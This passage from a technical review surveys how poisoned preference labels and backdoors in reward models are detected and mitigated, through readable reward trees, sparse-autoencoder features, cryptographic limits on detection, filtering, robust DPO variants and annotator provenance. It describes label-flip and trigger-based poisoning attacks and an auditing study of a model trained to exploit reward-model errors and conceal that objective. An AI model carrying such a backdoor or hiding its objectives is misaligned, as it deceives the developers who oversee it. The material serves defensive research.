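People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output, so they did understand it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted participants from the unusual number of bathrooms. The effect of the warning fits this explanation. The third experiment is harder to interpret because it also left out a step in which participants guessed the model's prediction. In the first two experiments, that guess may have anchored their final estimates.

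These participants were laypeople pricing one apartment at a time, and nobody had asked them to check the model for mistakes. The researchers designed the strange apartments after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Readability therefore helped the people examining the model but not those using it. A shop that expects its staff to notice odd rankings during ordinary work may gain little from a readable model unless it also assigns somebody to review it.

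The third and fourth experiments suggest two ways to organise that review. Reviewers could write down how they expect certain products to score before they open the model, and software could flag products with unusual combinations of features. Neither method has been shown to expose a planted error, since the mistake in these experiments arose by accident during ordinary training.

### Reward trees that exposed an error before policy training

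Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, looked for mistakes in reward models learned from preferences. In a differentiable tree, each split gives an input a probability of going left:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w·x + b)))

where x is the input, w and b are learned, and β controls how sharp the split is. The reward is the average of the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. These probabilities change smoothly, so a program can train the whole tree at once on the Bradley–Terry loss, whereas Bewley and colleagues' reward trees needed several separate stages. After training, the developer can use only the most likely leaf, which leaves one path to read for each reward.

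One test used CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. A simulated annotator preferred recordings in which the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. The cart moved randomly in the recordings, and the pole usually fell long before the cart went too far, so the comparisons contained little evidence about the cart's position.

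Kalra and Brown trained a tree with three splits and plotted how each split responded to angle and position. The plots showed that the tree rewarded a nearly upright pole but had no clear boundary for the cart's position. They then trained policies to see whether this mattered. The table gives the average score out of 200.

| Reward used to train the policy | Usual starting position | Start near the edge of the allowed range |
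|---|---|---|
| Tree, average of all leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, most likely leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

A developer who tested only the usual starting position would have thought the tree was nearly perfect. With the neural reward model, Kalra and Brown had to train a policy to find the same error.

The tree was also too small to express the full preference. The acceptable region has four edges, two for the angle and two for the position, but each path through the tree has only two splits. But the neural network did not have this limit, and its policy failed in the same way. This supports Kalra and Brown's view that the biased data caused the error.

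Inspecting the reward trees also exposed errors in two Atari games. In Breakout, where the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, the tree rewarded screens with missing bricks but apparently did not detect hits. In Beam Rider, it gave no reward to screens on which the player had just destroyed an enemy ship. A yellow flash marks that event, but a similar flash appears when the player loses a life, and the tree seems not to have distinguished the two. Policies trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing. Policies trained on the neural reward model did the same, but the problem was visible beforehand only in the tree.

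The trees for these games were much less readable than the one for CartPole. Each split passed the screen through a small neural network, so to understand a split, Kalra and Brown sorted screens by their probability of going left and compared the two extremes. A reviewer who does this has to guess the rule from examples, and would see a rare trigger only if some of the sorted screens contained it. Even without such networks, a tree with four levels of splits, trained on images of the digits 0 to 9, was hard to interpret.

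The readable models also led to lower game scores. The table gives the interquartile mean of the scores, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters. For the trees, it shows the better of two training settings.

| Game | Tree, most likely leaf | Tree, average of all leaves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

The tree did better when it averaged all its leaves, but then no single path explains a reward.

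In all these tests, Kalra and Brown already knew the true reward, which made the errors easy to recognise. Independent reviewers might have missed them, especially in CartPole, where the error was a missing rule. A planted branch would at least be visible in the model, but an attacker can choose one that sounds reasonable, whereas errors caused by a biased dataset are not chosen to look plausible.

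### Reading parts of a neural reward model

Sparse autoencoders offer a partial substitute for a readable rule. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then used sparse autoencoders to split the models' internal activity into 16,384 features. They picked out the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected replies, asked GPT-4o to judge from examples whether each one concerned safety, and kept 32. In a separate check of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80% of the time.

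The researchers used the 32 features to score every comparison. A high score means the preferred reply activates the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than the rejected reply does. To test whether the score identifies influential labels, they flipped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, retrained the reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons.

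| Labels flipped | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5%, random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| 0.5%, highest scores | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5%, highest scores | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Flipping about 510 preference labels selected using the features lowered safety accuracy by eight or nine points and barely affected ordinary chat. The labels found this way therefore mattered to safety in particular.

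Shi and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons, and safety accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Removing comparisons at random changed accuracy by up to about one point, so the improvement is modest.

The paper doesn't test whether the method can find planted flips, but the formula suggests it might. Flipping a label swaps the preferred and rejected replies, which reverses the sign of the comparison's score. The comparisons in the table that do the most damage when flipped would therefore move from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where a developer who scored the poisoned data could find them. This assumes the features still track safety after the model has trained on the false labels.

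The developer would also find honest labels among the lowest-scoring comparisons. In one comparison with a negative score, the preferred reply explains how to misuse someone's personal information, and the label is probably a mistake. In another, a writer asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the annotator sensibly preferred a helpful reply to a refusal. Deleting all the lowest-scoring comparisons would remove examples that teach the model not to refuse harmless requests.

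The poisoned model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* provides a more direct test of planted errors. Suppressing the features that responded most to the known trigger repaired 95% of the reversed pairs. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen features repaired only 14%, so the features that responded to the trigger carried much of the backdoor. Their activity also showed where the trigger was in the prompt, which would help a reviewer who had a suspicious prompt but didn't know which part of it mattered.

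The repair made the model misorder about 4% of the pairs it had ordered correctly without the trigger. The researchers also checked whether their classifier could recognise changes it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 83% for new sentences added to the replies, and from 95% to 73% for paraphrases by a different language model. They did not test it on a new trigger.

The same study shows that finding text that reverses a reward model's preferences is weak evidence of an attack, because models can have this weakness without being poisoned. The researchers added a warning to the better reply and an endorsement to the worse one. On the Anthropic data, this reversed 33% to 76% of the correct orderings in three reward models that nobody had deliberately poisoned. It reversed only 27% in the poisoned model, whose trigger reversed 93%.

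### Searching without knowing the error

Reviewers rarely know what they are looking for. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that tested auditors under this condition. The organisers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

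| Access | Teams | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training data | 3 | 3 |
| Conversations with the model only | 1 | 0 |

The result suggests that reviewers can still investigate an opaque model if they have enough access. But all three successful teams had both the weights and the data, and only one team worked without them, so the outcome doesn't show how much each contributed. The hidden objective was also in a policy and affected its behaviour in many situations, so the teams had more chances to notice it than they would have with a reward error tied to one rare trigger.

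### A proven limit on detection

More access to a model doesn't always make planted errors easier to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors exist that no efficient program can detect. Their attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets the company change the classifier's answer on any input by slightly altering that input.

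One theorem applies to every kind of classifier but assumes that the investigator can only submit inputs and see outputs. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but infeasible to forge without the key. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, the investigator can't find any input on which the original and altered models differ. The researchers made no effort to hide the signature check, so somebody who read the altered model might notice it, but they still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

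The other theorem gives the investigator all the weights and the training data. It covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, such as

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

where the program draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and then trains only the output weights wᵢ. The company secretly draws the random numbers from a different distribution. Adding the key to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine, and with it the classification. Distinguishing these numbers from properly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient program can solve them. A similar theorem for another type of one-layer network relies on a different assumption.

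Language reward models fall outside the stronger theorem because training changes their hidden weights. Unlike the attacker Goldwasser and colleagues describe, a dishonest annotator can't choose the network's random numbers or add a signature check to its code, and they think backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable. A client who receives an eight-leaf tree is also safe from the signature attack, because the check would not fit in the tree.

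Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that false labels alone can't create this kind of secret. If false labels train a model to recognise a trigger, the training program has learned the trigger's rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples, each marked for whether it contains the trigger, can run the same program and learn the same rule. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, an attacker can't plant it with labels. The argument extends to poisoned preference pairs, but not to attackers who hide extra information in specially designed training inputs.

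Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the value at one secret position, the attacker's models detected it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate, the rate expected from guessing.

The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and finding them is usually the hardest part. Kaneko also tried collecting them with an automated search, varying the number of strings that had to appear together to activate the backdoor. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when the attacker supplied correct labels. With three to eight, the number roughly tripled, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used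 the exact text the model would write when the backdoor was active, which a real developer might not know.

### An attacker or an honest minority

The reviewer can find the suspect rule by reading the shop's tree, without this kind of search. In that branch, fragrance-free detergents with poor ratings score higher than better-rated ones, and only 50 of the 2,000 comparisons involve it. Suppose the people rechecking the labels agree with honest ones 63% of the time, as the researchers in Bai and colleagues' project did, and reject false ones equally often. If they recheck all 2,000, they will dispute about 750 labels, 19 of them false. Rechecking only the 50 reduces the disputed labels to about 26, including the same 19.

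But all 50 labels could be honest. People with allergies may well prefer a fragrance-free detergent that other customers rate poorly. If they had supplied the same 35 wins and 15 losses, the training program would have produced the same tree, so the shop couldn't tell from the tree whether the labels were honest. Rechecking the labels wouldn't settle it either, because reviewers without allergies would dispute the same 26.

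A branch that looks like sabotage may also be accidental. In Bewley and colleagues' chasing task, a leaf that rewarded a jet for being far from its target came entirely from honest labels. A reviewer who assumed that every strange branch was an attack would have wrongly blamed an annotator.

Deleting the branch would remove the seller's advantage but might also hide the products that allergic customers want, while keeping it might promote a bad detergent to everyone. Because the rule is readable, the shop can see this tradeoff and collect new comparisons from people who buy fragrance-free products. It could also apply the higher score only when a customer asks for such a product, which would serve the minority without changing anyone else's results. With a neural reward model, the shop would first have to discover that the preference existed. With either kind of model, it would need outside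 records to learn whether the 30 extra wins came from 30 customers or from one seller.

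## Filtering suspicious comparisons and training robustly

The shop's reviewers had to read a rule and doubt it before they could suspect the 30 false wins. A developer could instead try to limit the damage during training, by deleting suspicious comparisons, giving them less weight or changing the loss. These defences use only the comparisons, so they can be used even if nobody recorded who supplied each label.

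*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 methods for cleaning preference data. The methods use a language model judge, a reward model or simple rules to flag unreliable comparisons, then delete them or flip their labels. Flipping is riskier because it turns a correct label that was wrongly flagged into a false one.

### Four defences and what they assume

A loss filter trains a reward model on all the comparisons, deletes those with the highest loss and trains again. It assumes that false labels contradict what the model has learned from honest ones, which stops being true once the model has fitted the false labels. Some filters for backdoors make the opposite assumption, that poisoned examples have unusually low loss early in training because the trigger is easy to learn. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested such a filter on images with flipped labels. In the class under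 attack, 31% of the images it selected as clean were poisoned, compared with 17% in a random selection. A developer who doesn't know the type of attack can't be sure whether to delete the comparisons with the highest loss or those with the lowest.

Spectral filtering looks for a poisoned group that stands apart from the rest of the data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network, collect its internal representation of every example with a given label and subtract the average. They then find the direction in which the representations vary most, and delete the examples that lie furthest out along it. The number deleted is 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples. They prove that the two groups can be separated if

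(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is a cap on each group's variance in any direction. When 10% of the examples are poisoned, the averages must be about 8σ apart, and at 0.3% they must be about 45σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work at smaller distances, but the proof offers little help against small attacks.

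In Tran and colleagues' image experiments, the filter removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. It did much worse in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where the poisoned images had correct labels and representations close to those of clean images. The filter flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones, and in most tests the flagged images included none of the poisoned ones, while a random selection of 135 would have included around 15.

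Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift looks for a clean subset of the data instead of trying to catch every poisoned example. It splits the data so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. A small network learns to weight each example based on its loss. Several of these networks score the data, and the examples with the highest combined weights form the clean subset. Other defences can then use this subset as trusted data, but it has to be very clean, because a single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones reduced one detector's success from 99.95% to 3.11%.

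In image datasets, Meta-Sift often found subsets with no poisoned examples. It relies on the assumption that a model trained on honest data predicts other honest data well and poisoned data badly. Honest preference labels are much harder to predict than the contents of a photograph, so a high loss may only mean that people disagree.

ALIBI makes every label less certain instead of looking for false ones. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a way to keep labels private. Before training, ALIBI writes each comparison's label as two numbers, 1 for the recorded winner and 0 for the loser, and adds random noise to both. Each time training reaches the comparison, ALIBI uses Bayes' rule to combine the noisy numbers with the model's current prediction, and trains the model towards the resulting probability.

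If the noise has scale b, one label can shift the log-odds by at most 2/b, which is 1 when b = 2. In that case, if the model scores reply A 3 points above reply B, a false label for B still leaves A with a probability of at least 88%.

The same limit provides the privacy guarantee. Changing one label multiplies or divides the probability of any training result by at most e^(2/b), or 2.7 when b is 2. For 90 labels the factor is e^90, which is too large to be a useful limit. The Bayesian step also corrects only for the noise that ALIBI added. If a question has enough labels, the model learns the recorded share of wins, including the false ones. ALIBI should therefore help when a few false labels contradict a pattern that many honest labels support, and do little when false labels make up most of the relevant evidence.

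### Why a false preference need not be an outlier

A label flip leaves the prompt and both replies unchanged, so a filter can detect it only from how the label relates to the replies. That relation is weak in preference data. Wu and colleagues argue that even people checking labels by hand can't reliably identify false ones, because an unusual label may reflect a real but unusual preference.

Image labels are easier to check than preference labels because they usually have a right answer. Professional labellers in Zeng and colleagues' study caught about 92% of flipped image labels, but they also flagged 9% of clean images. At those rates, people checking 30,000 comparisons, 90 of them flipped, would catch about 83 of the flips and wrongly flag about 2,700 unflipped labels.

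A concentrated attack can make the honest labels look like outliers. In the earlier example, flipping 90 of the labels on 100 near-copies of a target gave those copies a 90% chance of winning. The loss is then 0.11 on each false label and 2.30 on each of the ten honest ones, so a loss filter would delete the honest labels first. Nearest-neighbour relabelling could also flip those ten labels. Paudice and colleagues based that method on the assumption that most flipped labels lie far from honest examples with the same label.

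Spectral filtering has difficulty separating honest comparisons from random flips when winners and losers cover the same subjects in similar language. Wu and colleagues adapted it to comparisons by putting the winner's features first and the loser's second, so a flip swaps the two halves. If the average winner has features a and the average loser has features b, the averages for honest and randomly flipped comparisons are √2 × ‖a − b‖ apart, which is small when a and b are similar. Flips aimed at one target may form a tighter group, but so do honest comparisons about the same subject.

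### Tests against targeted flips

Wu and colleagues tested all four defences against their promotion and demotion attacks, but left Meta-Sift out of the language-model test because it required too much computation. In that test, the attacker flipped 0.3% of the labels. None of the other three defences had a significant effect, and the attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

ALIBI did better elsewhere. In the robot data, it considerably weakened attacks on Hopper and Walker2D but not on Reacher, while loss and spectral filtering usually made little difference. In the Atari games, ALIBI was the most consistent defence, the loss filter was usually about as good, and spectral filtering was generally ineffective. ALIBI helped most clearly on the Amazon reviews, where it cut the attacks' success rate with 10% of labels flipped from 100% to about 60% for promotion and about 40% for demotion.

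Repetition in the language data may explain why ALIBI helped against an attack on 10% of the labels in one dataset but failed against an attack on 0.3% in another. If the 90 flips covered most of the comparisons involving near-copies of the target, few honest labels contradicted them, and ALIBI would have learned the false preference as if it were real. The researchers did not test this explanation.

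The evaluation also favoured the defences. The loss filter deleted 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, but a real developer would not know how many had been flipped. The attackers also did not change their methods in response to the defences.

### Limiting what any flip could do

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* does not try to identify false labels. Its two methods, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K, limit the effect that any K flips could have on a log-linear DPO policy. Each comparison gets a score equal to the length of the gradient shift that flipping its label would cause:

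s = β × ‖v‖

where v is the difference in features between the two replies. A flip reverses the direction of v but leaves its length the same, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't change any score. An attacker who injects comparisons chooses their features too, and the method's guarantee does not cover that case.

The developer sets K as an upper limit on the number of flips. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the one ranked r among the top K a weight of

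e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

where τ controls how gradual the change is. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the highest-scoring comparison has 9% of its normal weight, the one halfway down has 30%, and the last has almost 100%.

Trimming leaves two kinds of error. The first is the bias from losing honest information, which occurs even if nobody has flipped a label. The second is the effect of the flips that survive. With N comparisons, and δ as the highest score left after trimming, the average gradient differs from that of DPO on the full honest data by at most

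(Kδ + sum of the K highest scores) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

The first term limits the bias and the second limits the surviving attack.

Suppose ten of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2 and the rest score at most 0.5. Ordinary DPO has no trimming bias, and ten flips could shift its average gradient by up to 0.020. Trimming ten comparisons reduces the possible attack effect to about 0.005 but adds a bias of up to 0.025, for a total limit of 0.030. The total is always higher than the limit for ordinary DPO because the formula's first term already includes the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, which is the most that K flips could shift the average gradient without a defence. The formula therefore never guarantees that trimming will help. The actual bias can be much smaller than its limit if the deleted comparisons would have changed the policy in the same way as the remaining ones.

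The researchers also tried penalizing the squared distance between the policy's weights and their starting values. This makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the gradient, but also less responsive to honest labels.

### Results on three datasets

The main experiment used 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and a log-linear policy with 384 features. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels, or 48,000, in every test except the one without an attack, and they call this a severe stress test. They selected labels at random, selected those with the highest scores, or selected those whose flips would push the policy in the opposite direction from honest training.

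The table gives each policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a policy trained by ordinary DPO on honest labels. Lower is better, and 0 means the two policies give every reply the same probability.

| Training method | No attack, K = 0 | Random flips | Highest-scoring flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
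| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it deleted. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence. It deleted the 48,000 comparisons with the highest scores, but only 42% of the flipped comparisons were among them. Trim-K therefore removed about 27,800 honest comparisons and left the same number of false ones in place. The share of false labels fell only from 30% to 25%.

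Trim-K with the penalty reduced the distance in the targeted attack to 0.118, compared with 0.289 for ordinary DPO. The penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, so trimming accounted for only about 7% of the improvement.

Trimming also does harm when the developer guards against an attack that never happened. With honest labels and K set to 48,000, the distance was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K, both less than the 0.069 that the penalty alone caused.

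A second experiment used smaller samples from three datasets, each with 6,000 training comparisons, and averaged the results of three runs. It again used the targeted attack and set K equal to the number of flips. It measured the distance between policies on only two replies per prompt, so these distances can't be compared with the ones above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
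|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

At 5%, the penalty increased the distance to about twice as much or more, and Trim-K without the penalty brought no improvement. One reason is that the attack was weak at this budget and cancelled only about a third of the gradient it needed to. The methods with the penalty were clearly better than ordinary DPO on all three datasets only at 20% and 30%. Soft-Trim-K's results usually fell between those of DPO and Trim-K.

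The researchers also fixed the attack at 20% of the labels and varied K from zero to 32% of the dataset. Without the penalty, a larger K generally made the results worse. On HH-RLHF, for example, the distance rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 with the most. With the penalty, it stayed between 0.063 and 0.064. When the researchers picked K by comparing the results with an honestly trained policy, they usually chose no trimming for the methods without the penalty and often the maximum for those with it. A real developer has no such policy to compare with. A developer who sets K too low may also lose the guarantee without noticing, because it doesn't apply if the attacker flipped more than K labels.

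These tests give little evidence about narrow attacks such as promoting one product. The measure averages over many prompts, so a policy could give a dangerous answer to a few of them and still score close to 0. The language-model attack also flipped 0.3% of labels, a far smaller share than in the tests where these defences helped.

The method's theory also covers only log-linear policies, because the effect of a flip on a neural network changes during training. In a preliminary test with a small neural policy and 30% of labels flipped, the distance was 0.213 without a defence, 0.297 with Trim-K, and 0.115 with Trim-K and the penalty. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced the last figure to 0.106.

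### Losses designed for random noise

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* notes that research on robust preference learning usually assumes random errors. Robust DPO (rDPO) shows why that assumption matters. Let ℓ(m) be the ordinary loss when the recorded winner leads by m, and let q be the share of labels that the developer believes are wrong. rDPO replaces the loss with

((1 − q) ℓ(m) − q ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2q)

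If each label flips at random with probability q, the average of this expression equals the loss on the correct label. With q = 0.3, the expression becomes 1.75 ℓ(m) − 0.75 ℓ(−m), so the method gives each label extra weight and subtracts what random flips would add on average.

Compared with the ordinary loss, the correction also multiplies the effect of each label flip on the gradient by 1/(1 − 2q), or 2.5 when q is 0.3. The extra weight on honest labels makes up for this when flips are random and spread over the data, but an attacker can choose flips that all push the model in the same direction.

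*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* compares rDPO with three other losses. DR-DPO gives less weight to comparisons with high loss, while KLDPO gives them more. WDPO adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the starting policy. KLDPO and WDPO are designed to handle differences between the training data and the people who will use the model. The paper uses the same setting and measure here as in the main experiment.

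| Loss | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

With random flips, rDPO was about a quarter as far from the honest policy as ordinary DPO. With targeted flips, it was almost four times as far away as ordinary DPO, although the researchers had given it the correct flip rate of 30% in both cases.

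An average rate can't limit a concentrated attack because the rate may be much higher where it matters. In the example with 100 near-copies, the 90 flips make up 0.3% of a dataset of 30,000 comparisons but 90% of the comparisons about the target. If the recorded share of wins is w, rDPO aims for

(w − q) / (1 − 2q)

With w = 0.9 and q = 0.003, the result is 90.2%, so the correction slightly increases the error. The developer would need to know the rate of false labels for this group, and someone who knew that could remove them.

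WDPO and KLDPO withstood the targeted attack better than any version of Trim-K. Their results hardly varied between columns, but they were about 0.09 from the honest policy even with no labels flipped. For WDPO, the likely reason is its penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. This weakens the influence of false labels, but the policy also learns less from honest ones.

### What happens to honest minorities

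Suppose 100 honest people compare two replies, and 90 prefer A while ten prefer B. A reward model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss gives A a 90% chance of being preferred. The ten labels for B have the highest loss, so a loss filter deletes them first. If it deletes five, A's estimated chance rises to about 95%, and the reward model overstates how widely people agree.

Some of the noise-robust losses go further. With q = 0.1, rDPO's formula gives A a 100% chance of winning, since it treats the ten preferences for B as random errors. A developer who estimates the noise rate from how often annotators disagree would make this mistake. At the setting used in the experiment, DR-DPO in effect maximises the average probability that the model gives to the recorded winners, which also pushes A to 100% in this example. If an attacker supplied 60% of the labels on some question, DR-DPO would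 push the false preference to 100%.

ALIBI treats minorities more evenly. With enough labels to average out its noise, it should preserve the 90-to-10 split, for the same reason that it preserves a false preference backed by many labels. But the noise may obscure a preference that only a few people recorded.

Trim-K doesn't use which reply was preferred, so it can't single out a minority's answers. It deletes comparisons between very different replies, along with everyone's labels for them. If a minority's needs come up mainly in such comparisons, for instance between a refusal and detailed medical advice, trimming would still remove much of the evidence about those needs.

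A developer can avoid some of this harm by asking more people to judge the flagged comparisons instead of deleting them. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% in a dataset of 30,000 comparisons, the loss filter would flag 135, so collecting ten new judgements on each would require 1,350 judgements. If the new judges again split 90 to ten, that would show that the disagreement was real. In the example with near-copies, they would mostly confirm the ten honest labels that the filter had flagged, and the developer could then investigate why 90 almost identical comparisons had the opposite label. This works only if the new judges are independent of whoever supplied the original labels.

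## Tracing labels to the people who gave them

The detergent shop can find out where its 30 extra wins came from only if it recorded who supplied each label. That record also lets a developer judge all of one person's labels together instead of one comparison at a time.

### What a useful record holds

| Field | What to store | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | A code for whoever gave the label, and another for whoever wrote the prompt | Whether one source supplied most of the evidence for a preference |
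| Time | When the label arrived | Whether many labels on one subject arrived together |
| Route | The website, contractor or file the label came through | Whether suspicious labels share a supplier |
| Version | The versions of the instructions, software and dataset | Whether the labels changed when the instructions did |
| Signature | A code calculated from the label and its record with a secret key | Whether anybody altered either one afterwards |

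Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, and the check fails if a single character of the label or record has changed. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key submitted the label, but not that they chose it honestly. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) extends the idea to whole datasets, training software and finished models, with a manifest that lets a developer detect changes to any of them.

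Many public preference datasets don't include a code for each annotator. Anthropic's HH-RLHF files, which Rando and Tramèr poisoned, contain only the preferred and rejected conversations, and PKU-SafeRLHF has no annotator codes either. Developers who download either dataset can't use the methods below that depend on knowing the annotator. OpenAI's summarisation comparisons include a code for each worker, and an early release of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations includes anonymised user codes. PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people in many countries, links each rating to a participant's survey answers.

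### Testing each source as a group

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, used such records to find poisoned data before training the final model. Their examples were mostly sensors, but the method would work in the same way for annotators:

1. Attach a record to every example that the developer doesn't already trust.
2. Group these examples by one field, such as the device or account.
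3. Train one model on all of them and another on everything outside the first group.
4. Test both models on a small set of trusted examples.
5. If the model trained without the group does better, delete the group permanently. Then repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next group.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests single examples in this way. One false example among 1,000 usually changes a model too little for the test to detect, and the other false examples still support the same error after it is deleted. Testing all of an annotator's labels together makes the effect larger and requires less training. With 42,500 comparisons from 100 annotators, the developer would run 100 tests instead of 42,500.

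The researchers simulated ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, which supplied 200 false examples. These lowered a simple classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Testing by device began to help with 120 trusted examples, and with 280 it worked almost as well as removing exactly the false examples. An improved version of RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

The next table gives the classifier's accuracy in a second experiment, which varied the number of dishonest devices and the amount of data each device supplied.

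| Examples per device | Dishonest devices | No false data | No defence | Tested by device | Tested one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 87.3% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.4% | 50.6% |
| 10 | 70% | 76.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 50 | 40% | 92.7% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 50.0% |

In the fourth row, testing by device did worse than no defence, probably because it deleted some honest devices, and each mistake removed 50 good examples. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such mistakes do more harm when groups are large. The experiments were also easier than a real investigation because dishonest devices sent only false data. An annotator who gives false labels only occasionally also supplies useful ones, so deleting that person's work might lower accuracy on the trusted test.

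The method finds only errors that affect the trusted test. Baracaldo and colleagues considered an attacker who wanted to make the whole model worse. But the 212 false labels in the opening case didn't lower accuracy on ordinary pairs, so step 5 would probably keep the attacker's group unless the test prompts contained the trigger.

The developer doesn't know the trigger but has records of which prompts each annotator wrote. Trusted people could relabel a sample of one annotator's prompts and use it to test that annotator's group. If 212 of the annotator's 1,700 comparisons contained the trigger, a sample of 200 would include about 25 of them. Nobody appears to have tested this on preference data, and it would cost far more than one shared test set.

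### Without a trusted test

If no data can be trusted, Baracaldo and colleagues randomly split each source's data in half between a training set and a test set. When they test a source, they remove its data from both sets so that the source can't influence its own evaluation.

They illustrate the reason with a simple classifier trained on 200 honest points and 30 false ones from a single source. Removing that source's points from the training data moved the classifier's boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. But when the points stayed in the test data, measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the better classifier disagreed with the false labels. With the points removed from the test data too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

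One dishonest source can still protect another. In a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, the same group simulated one source that shifted the boundary and another whose false points made the shifted boundary look correct. Removing the first source lowered measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, so that source appeared useful. The second source was still detectable, and the researchers suggest retesting every source whenever one turns out to be poisoned. With 850 annotators, that could require hundreds of thousands of tests instead of 850.

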